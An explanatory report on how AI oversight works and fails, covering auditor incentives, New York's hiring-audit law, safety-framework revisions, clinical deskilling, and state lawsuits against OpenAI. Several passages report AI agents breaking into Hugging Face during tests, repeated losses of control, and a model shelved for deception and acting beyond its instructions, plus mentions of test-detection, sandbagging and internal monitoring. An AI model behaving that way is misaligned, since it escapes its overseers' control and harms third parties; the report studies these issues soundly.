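Even where reporting is required, reports are hard to compare if each authority asks for different facts. An international standard on what an AI incident report should contain was still a draft in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list of AI standards.

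### Who may audit AI

Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Doctors and accountants need a licence in most countries, but AI auditing has no common exam, register or disciplinary body. Auditors include large accounting firms, university groups, small start-ups and nonprofits that specialise in frontier models.

Parts of a profession are starting to form. A 2025 international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. A management system is a company's procedures for handling AI, such as who approves a release and who keeps the records. But an auditor could truthfully certify Northgate's procedures without finding out whether Heron helps poisoners. The list from Portail Qualité also includes a 2026 European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

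The EU's AI Act has a stricter category of auditor, the notified body, which a national authority must approve before it can assess high-risk systems. But the Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers may assess them internally only if they have applied harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist, the provider generally has to use a notified body, so delays in the standards also create more work for auditors.

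In most cases the company under examination chooses and pays its auditor, as is also normal in financial auditing. If two firms offer to audit Heron, and one has a reputation for delaying releases, Northgate has an obvious reason to hire the other. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt may give Northgate the benefit of the doubt in close cases, because it hopes to be hired again next year. Some testers of frontier models avoid part of this problem by refusing payment, but they still need the company's permission to see a model before its release.

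Auditors' access to AI systems varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, or retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

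An auditor with black-box access might send Heron 10,000 questions about toxins and get 10,000 refusals, but some unusual wording could still produce useful instructions. With white-box access, the auditor could search for that wording much more efficiently, or remove Heron's tendency to refuse and measure how much dangerous information it can provide. Companies reasonably object that weights are extremely valuable and that every additional person with access is a security risk. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through secure connections or on the company's premises.

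The law can require more. Under the AI Act, a notified body may examine a provider's training and test data, and in some cases the model itself. A firm that Northgate hired voluntarily would not have these rights. The September 2026 pact between Trump and the AI companies promises independent audits, and the value of that promise depends heavily on the same details.

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, studied audits in other fields and concluded that adding auditors would not be enough to hold AI companies to account. They recommended accreditation for auditors, a national system for reporting incidents, and legal protection for outsiders who investigate without a company's permission. Their argument supports the view that the parts of oversight depend on one another. It also raises the possibility of governments building every part on the list and still getting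 poor results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence on how to make third-party audits honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom the factories chose and paid. Regulators suspected that many reports were false, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy.

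They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories over two years. They left 240 factories under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could no longer choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
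4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they became more truthful only at the factories under the new one. This suggests that the old system caused the false reports, rather than a lack of skill or a few dishonest individuals. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat made random assignment part of its official scheme in 2015.

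The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that only changed who pays, for example, might see much less benefit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment that the same economists ran in Gujarat at about the same time. They roughly doubled how often the regulator inspected some factories, and average pollution barely fell. The regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to factories it was unlikely to punish. Together, the experiments suggest that good incentives can matter more than additional checks.

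AI regulators could copy much of the Gujarat scheme. A central fund could collect fees from developers and assign auditors at random, provided enough qualified firms existed. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Chimney emissions have a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers should get similar readings. Competent auditors could reach different conclusions about Heron if they used different prompts, token limits or definitions of danger, so checks on auditors would work best once there were agreed standards for testing. An AI model, unlike a chimney, may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

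### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to build an audit system for AI. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer may pay for the audit.

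The main calculation compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. The auditor makes this comparison for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected candidate might sue under another one.

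Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 13 of the required notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had a visible audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not use automated tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters still have the final say, conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell this employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". This is a serious design flaw because the public can't count the violations.

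Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish their ratios. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although fines can accumulate daily. Publishing a poor ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more.

Enforcement has been weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in about two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

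The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had no specialists in these tools, and it hadn't asked the city's technology office for help with the review.

New York's experience weakens the simplest form of this view, in which oversight fails because nobody has built the parts. The city had a statute, an enforcement agency, a definition of an independent auditor and a standard calculation, but the system still produced very little. Defenders can reply that New York built only some of the parts, since it had no minimum ratio, no register of the tools in use and no reliable way to receive complaints. That is fair, but the view can't be tested if any failure counts as proof of another missing part. It is more useful when its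 supporters say in advance which parts are essential.

Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally makes auditors more honest. It would not have been enough for New York, because most of the employers in the count had no visible audit to improve. The city would first need to know which employers use these tools, perhaps by requiring vendors to disclose their customers.

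## The view that oversight decays inside companies and professions

Laws, standards and auditors depend on people who take safety rules seriously and know enough to notice when something is wrong. Some researchers think these habits and skills can fade without anyone deciding to weaken oversight. Inside a company, commercial pressure can wear down safety routines. In a profession, people who let AI do a task can lose the ability to do or check it themselves, which is known as deskilling.

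### How a safety margin shrinks

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how commercial pressure affects safety. He pictured daily work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to work. Both tend to push the work towards an accident. People feel budgets and deadlines every day, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident until one happens.

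Extra layers of protection can hide the danger of weakening one of them. Suppose Northgate relies on an outside test of Heron, a longer internal test, and monitoring after release. One manager skips the outside test to save time, and nothing bad happens because the internal test catches the problems. Another manager, who doesn't know the outside test was skipped, then shortens the internal test.

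*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle accident by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation comes to treat such shortcuts as acceptable, even when they repeatedly break its own safety rules. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Suppose Northgate's rules require six weeks of testing, but a deadline leaves only four. The managers review the evidence, decide that four weeks is enough this time, and record their reasons. The release goes well. For the next model, four weeks is normal, and the managers discuss whether three would be enough.

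Nobody at Northgate has hidden anything or acted in bad faith. Vaughan thought the same was largely true of the people she studied, who followed their organisation's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. If so, replacing a few careless managers would not solve the problem.

A run of good results is also weak evidence that a shortcut is safe, because such a run can be likely even when the shortcut greatly increases the risk. If the shorter tests raised the chance of a serious incident from 0.1% to 2% per release, Northgate would still have a 67% chance of completing 20 releases without one (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), compared with 98% under full testing.

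### Safety teams that closed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, in October 2024, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

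Closing a team can leave gaps in a company's safety procedures. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that named Superalignment among the teams that would help assess dangerous models. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team five months later.

These closures are weaker evidence of decay than they look, because companies reorganise often and OpenAI moved many of the staff to other teams, where they may have gone on doing similar work. The number of people working on safety and the computing power they receive would be better measures, but companies rarely publish either. Leike's account is stronger evidence than the closures because he ran one of the teams and reported that a promised resource did not arrive, as Rasmussen's theory would predict.

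### Commitments added and dropped

Written policies leave a clearer record. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, has a similar structure. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up.

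| Date | Company | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Research on new dangers, such as models that underperform on purpose | Persuasion as a risk category; a requirement to test fine-tuned models |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | | Protection of model weights against some insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular published risk reports, with outside review in some cases | The promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
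| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of many more training runs and tests | |

OpenAI said in its list of changes that it would still address persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first version of the framework had covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change on fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad it had updated the framework, according to Fortune (2025).

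Vague rules are easier to stretch than precise ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objected that the 2025 version leaves it very unclear how much assurance misuse safeguards must provide. If OpenAI accepted slightly weaker evidence for each new model, outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken a rule.

Competition explains some of the changes. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer. In November 2026, OpenAI called for shared rules, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). These explanations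 closely resemble Rasmussen's account of commercial pressure, although here they come from the companies themselves.

The changes fit normalisation of deviance less well. Vaughan described people who left a rule in place and gradually stopped noticing that they were breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rewrote their rules and published the new text, so critics can see and attack the decision. Anthropic's change of May 2025 is the most suspicious. The company narrowed the set of insiders it had to guard against under one of its security levels about a week before it first applied that level to a model. But a company may discover that a rule is unrealistic only when it tries to comply, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic put the release first.

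It has become harder for developers to change their safety frameworks quietly. Under California's frontier AI act, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach and goes further than the law in places.

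### What the companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures transparency across many companies. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from.

| Edition | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

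The rise in 2024 came partly from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed information for the first time. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, making some harder to satisfy, and added several new companies that scored low. The 2025 changes may therefore explain much of the apparent fall.

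Individual scores are more informative, though the change in indicators affects them too. Meta fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. IBM's score shows that the harder test did not force every company down, and that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses and is not racing to build the most capable models. The index measures openness, so a secretive company could still have strict safety rules.

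### The model that OpenAI shelved

Some recent decisions went against commercial pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did so after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

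In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Its new system examines a model's internal activity as the model works and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

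The framework affected what OpenAI did, which a policy that nobody took seriously would not have done. Axios reported that the company slowed Astra's development because the framework required it to. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first "Critical" model, which meant stronger safeguards.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

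OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence against a strong version of the decay view, in which company safety teams no longer have any influence on releases. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable. The sacrifice was smaller than it might have been, though, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

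The decision's timing also limits its value as evidence. Organisations usually tighten their rules after an accident, and OpenAI shelved the model within three months of the Hugging Face break-in. Rasmussen and Vaughan focused mostly on the quieter years between accidents, when managers see the cost of a precaution every day but not the accidents it prevents. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A better test would be whether the company still runs this monitoring after two years without an incident, and whether staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms still pause the work when they are unsure.

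### Losing the skill to check a machine

Deskilling is a problem for oversight because many rules rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

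Four Polish clinics introduced the tool in late 2021. From then on, doctors did colonoscopies with or without AI help, assigned at random by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
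|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after the clinics had AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, however, and other things changed at about the same time as the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but in this study doctors using AI found them at a slightly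 lower rate than doctors working alone had a few months earlier. That would be odd if the only change was that doctors had become worse at working unaided.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Osmani suggested that they might only have changed their habits. A doctor who expects AI to point things out may look less carefully when it is off. This is no better for the patient, but a hospital could correct a bad habit much faster than it could rebuild a lost skill. The average number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same, so the extra misses may have been mostly less dangerous growths.

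A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

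The Norwegian trial is more reliable in several ways. It was larger, was planned in advance, and ran for more than three years. Its result for experienced doctors is also precise enough that their odds of detection probably did not fall as much as in the Polish study, although the two studies measured different things. But the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. If AI mainly makes people less attentive when they expect its help, the Polish clinics are the better guide to ordinary practice. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last period.

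This leaves little direct evidence that AI causes doctors to lose skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with such evidence, the Polish one. AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results later, but the study included only six people.

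### Keeping the overseer competent

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies the argument to all human oversight of AI and concludes that better AI can weaken that oversight. A person stays competent by doing a task, but a better AI system does more of the task, so its human overseer gets less practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that AI has drafted may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

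Part of this is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. In flight simulator studies cited in the article, pilots made errors about 55% of the time even when they had the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake. This differs from deskilling because the pilots could have caught the mistakes, while a deskilled overseer might look carefully and still not see anything wrong.

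The article recommends three remedies:

- Rules should require overseers to show that they can overrule the system, rather than only that someone was present.
- Organisations should make people practise without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.
- Democratic institutions should train more people who understand AI models and can explain them to politicians and the public.

The second remedy is plausible, but the Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After the doctors got the AI tool, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If their unaided performance fell because of the tool, it fell despite a great deal of practice. Hospitals might also need to measure unaided performance and tell doctors their results. The first remedy would provide such a measure, since an employer could occasionally insert errors into the AI's work and record how many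 the reviewer catches.

AI companies may face the same problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Automated detectors already screen its models' activity and pass only potential problems to automated investigators. The company has little choice, because people can't read all of that activity. But engineers who see only the monitoring system's alarms may get worse at noticing what it misses, as radiologists might if they only confirm what AI has marked.

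### Does AI damage institutions by design?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the much broader claim that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions." By institutions they mean the shared norms and roles that govern a field such as law, journalism or higher education, rather than any particular court or university. They attribute the damage to three effects.

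The first is deskilling on a larger scale. Institutions pass on knowledge slowly from one generation to the next, and this stops if beginners hand the work to a machine. AI also shortens decision-making, leaving fewer points at which someone might stop, disagree or refuse. Finally, AI isolates people, because those who deal mostly with a machine that adapts to them get less practice in working with others and accepting shared rules.

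An AI safety regulator could suffer from the first two. Suppose its junior inspectors use AI to summarise Northgate's test results and draft their findings. They finish sooner, but they may never learn what a suspicious result looks like, and nobody has the argument over the draft that might have exposed a mistake. A more accurate model would not solve this. Hartzog and Silbey stress that AI does most of this harm when it works exactly as intended (Hendrix, 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*).

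Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI's flaws with an ideal of how institutions are supposed to work. Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect AI advice is no advice. Perlman wants people to judge each use of AI separately and weigh its benefits against its harms to the institution.

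Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers in Jotwell, thought the reply somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are concerned with the norms that hold institutions together as well as with what institutions produce. But he also pointed out that many of these norms were weakening before AI became common. AI might be speeding up a decline that has other causes.

Perlman's question seems useful for oversight, where the realistic alternative to AI is often that nobody does the work. If a regulator receives 5,000 incident reports and has three inspectors, AI that sorts the reports badly may be better than leaving them unread. Hartzog and Silbey's warning applies much more strongly if the regulator has enough inspectors and replaces half of them with AI. The Norwegian trial is some evidence against the claim that AI necessarily erodes expertise, but it measured one technical skill and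 can't show what happens to an institution's norms over decades.

### A simulation of decay

Some researchers have tried to calculate how fast the decay could happen. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a paper from March 2026, simulated governments that hand more and more decisions to very advanced AI. Capacity in the simulation means people's ability to challenge and change what the AI recommends. It changes each year as follows:

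next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions handed to AI − 0.09 if people leave their skills unused)

Suppose an agency starts with a capacity of 100 and loses only the 9% a year for disuse. After ten years it has 100 × 0.91¹⁰, or about 39. If it also hands every decision to AI, it loses 17% a year in total and has about 16 left after ten years. In Sahoo's main estimate, capacity would pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years.

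The evidence for the 9% is very poor. Sahoo claims that people lose 10–20% of a complex skill each month without practice, but the paper cited for this, Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown's *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about how people remember words for a few seconds. The 9% also doesn't match the claimed monthly rate, since someone who lost 10% of a skill every month would lose 72% in a year.

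The 8% figure has similar problems. One of its sources is a 1989 book that supposedly measured what the British prison service lost through privatisation, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Sahoo also tries to confirm the theory with American budget figures, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The 2007 amount is given as 86% of all federal spending, but the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion was closer to 6%.

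Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and tried others, from 3% to 15% for delegation and from 2% to 15% for disuse. The point of no return came in every case, after 8 to 50 years. This consistency is weaker support for the result than it seems, because the equation has no term for hiring, training or practice, so capacity could only fall.

Adding such a term changes the result. Suppose the same agency loses 9% of its capacity each year but gains 4.5 points through recruitment and training. Its capacity falls to about 69 after ten years and eventually settles at 50, where the yearly loss equals the gain. If the agency gains 9 points a year, its capacity stays at 100. A useful estimate of decay would therefore have to measure both how quickly an overseer loses skills and how quickly it replaces them.

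## The view that oversight is growing or should stay light

Some people think AI oversight has grown a great deal since 2023 and is still growing, so they reject the premise that it is failing. Others, who may or may not agree that oversight is growing, think governments should pass few AI-specific rules.

### A short baseline

Anyone who says that AI oversight is eroding has to choose a starting date, and the choice largely determines the answer.

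| Function | January 2023 | Early January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institutes that test frontier models | None | Yes, with companies' consent | Yes, with companies' consent |
| Duty to report safety tests to the US government | No | Yes | No |
| EU fines for providers of general-purpose models | No | Not yet in force | Yes |
| Duty to report critical safety incidents to California | No | No | Yes |

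People who hold this view measure changes in oversight from 2023 rather than from January 2025, when Trump revoked the federal reporting duty. That duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and several other kinds of oversight have been introduced for the first time since 2023. Supporters of this view therefore see the American losses of 2025 as a step down from a brief peak rather than the decline of an established system.

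However, almost any growth looks impressive when it starts from zero. If overseers' capacity had tripled since 2023 while their work had grown tenfold, the share of that work they could cover would have fallen by 70%. Someone who believes oversight is growing could accept those figures and still object to the word "erosion", because an agency that grows too slowly needs different help from one that is decaying.

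The argument also applies only to institutions that deal specifically with AI. Courts, consumer protection agencies and the medical profession are much older, so researchers can reasonably ask whether they work less well than they did ten years ago.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

Supporters of this view find some of their best evidence in those older institutions. American state attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead their customers, whatever they sell. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, without having to wait for a new AI regulator.

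*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced users' delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the lawsuits are closer to one campaign than to eight independent judgements.

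The demands of the eight U.S. states suing OpenAI go well beyond an ordinary consumer complaint. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

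OpenAI replied that it has parental controls and other protections for younger users. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of the alleged harms may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

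These are still allegations, but states have won large concessions from a technology company through lawsuits before. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Texas and California sued after the eight states did, so at least eleven states were suing OpenAI by mid-November.

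### Can a lawsuit come early enough?

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt, and they are slow. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, almost three years before the settlement. An AI company could release and replace several frontier models in that time.

Defenders of general law reply that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. This works only if the company would have to pay, and the legal scholar Kolt (2024) thinks AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Spending $2 billion to remove the danger would leave society $8 billion better off, but the company would have no financial reason to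 do it.

Courts can also order a company to change its future conduct. Texas wants OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. This answers the objection about timing, but it creates a problem for people who want oversight to stay light. With such an order, one judge would in effect set up a licensing system for one company without a vote in any legislature. Different state courts could also issue conflicting orders, like the conflicting state laws Trump complains about.

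### Tests that no customer sees

Consumer protection law fits a chatbot with millions of users much better than an experimental model inside a company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used two arguments to address this problem when he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as secure and closely monitored. It also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares.

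The argument about misleading statements could discourage companies from describing their tests, because a company that never described them would be harder to sue. The nuisance argument doesn't depend on what the company said, but a judge may not accept that a software test counts as a nuisance.

The fines might also be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted each misled user as a violation. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices.

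Bonta's investigation of OpenAI is better evidence for this view. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control, and Bonta, a state official using ordinary law, learned of dozens more. But he accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The EU's AI Office could fine a provider for withholding documents, whereas Bonta would have to ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

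OpenAI says it has cooperated with Bonta's office. It also objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Earlier that month, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same state law, in a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But that law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for a campaign group.

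### Insurers and customers

Supporters of light regulation also expect insurers and customers to demand evidence of safety. An insurer that covered Northgate against lawsuits would lose money if Heron caused harm, so it might insist on an outside test or charge more if Northgate refused one. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2022 proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to use private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts.

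Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, which are scarce for frontier AI. They also cap their payouts, so they have little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above the cap.

Business customers can make similar demands. That may be one reason IBM discloses much more than its competitors, although one company is weak evidence. Customers' demands also mostly protect the customers themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI's internal tests, which its customers had little reason to ask about.

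### The case for fewer special rules

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues for restraint in *Law Proofing the Future*, published in March 2026. He says new technologies tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that is often worse than the general law it displaces. His examples include the printing press, magazines and elevators. He thinks courts can deal with AI by applying the existing law on fraud, negligence, contracts and defamation, one case at a time.

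He opposes early rules because legislators have to guess how the technology will develop. The information they would need is scattered among many developers and users, or doesn't exist yet. Once the guess is in a statute, he argues, agencies add detail through procedures so slow that they avoid changing the rules later. Developers then design their products to fit those rules, and a better design that nobody foresaw may be hard to sell.

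Dickinson sees slow rulemaking as a reason to write fewer rules that will need updating, while others cite it as a reason to give regulators more capacity.

Early rules can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

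The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules and Colorado's replacement of its 2024 law partly support this view. The first versions probably had problems, as Dickinson would expect. But legislators changed both laws fairly quickly, which is evidence against the claim that mistakes in early rules become hard to correct. California exempted most start-ups from its frontier AI law by applying it only to the largest developers.

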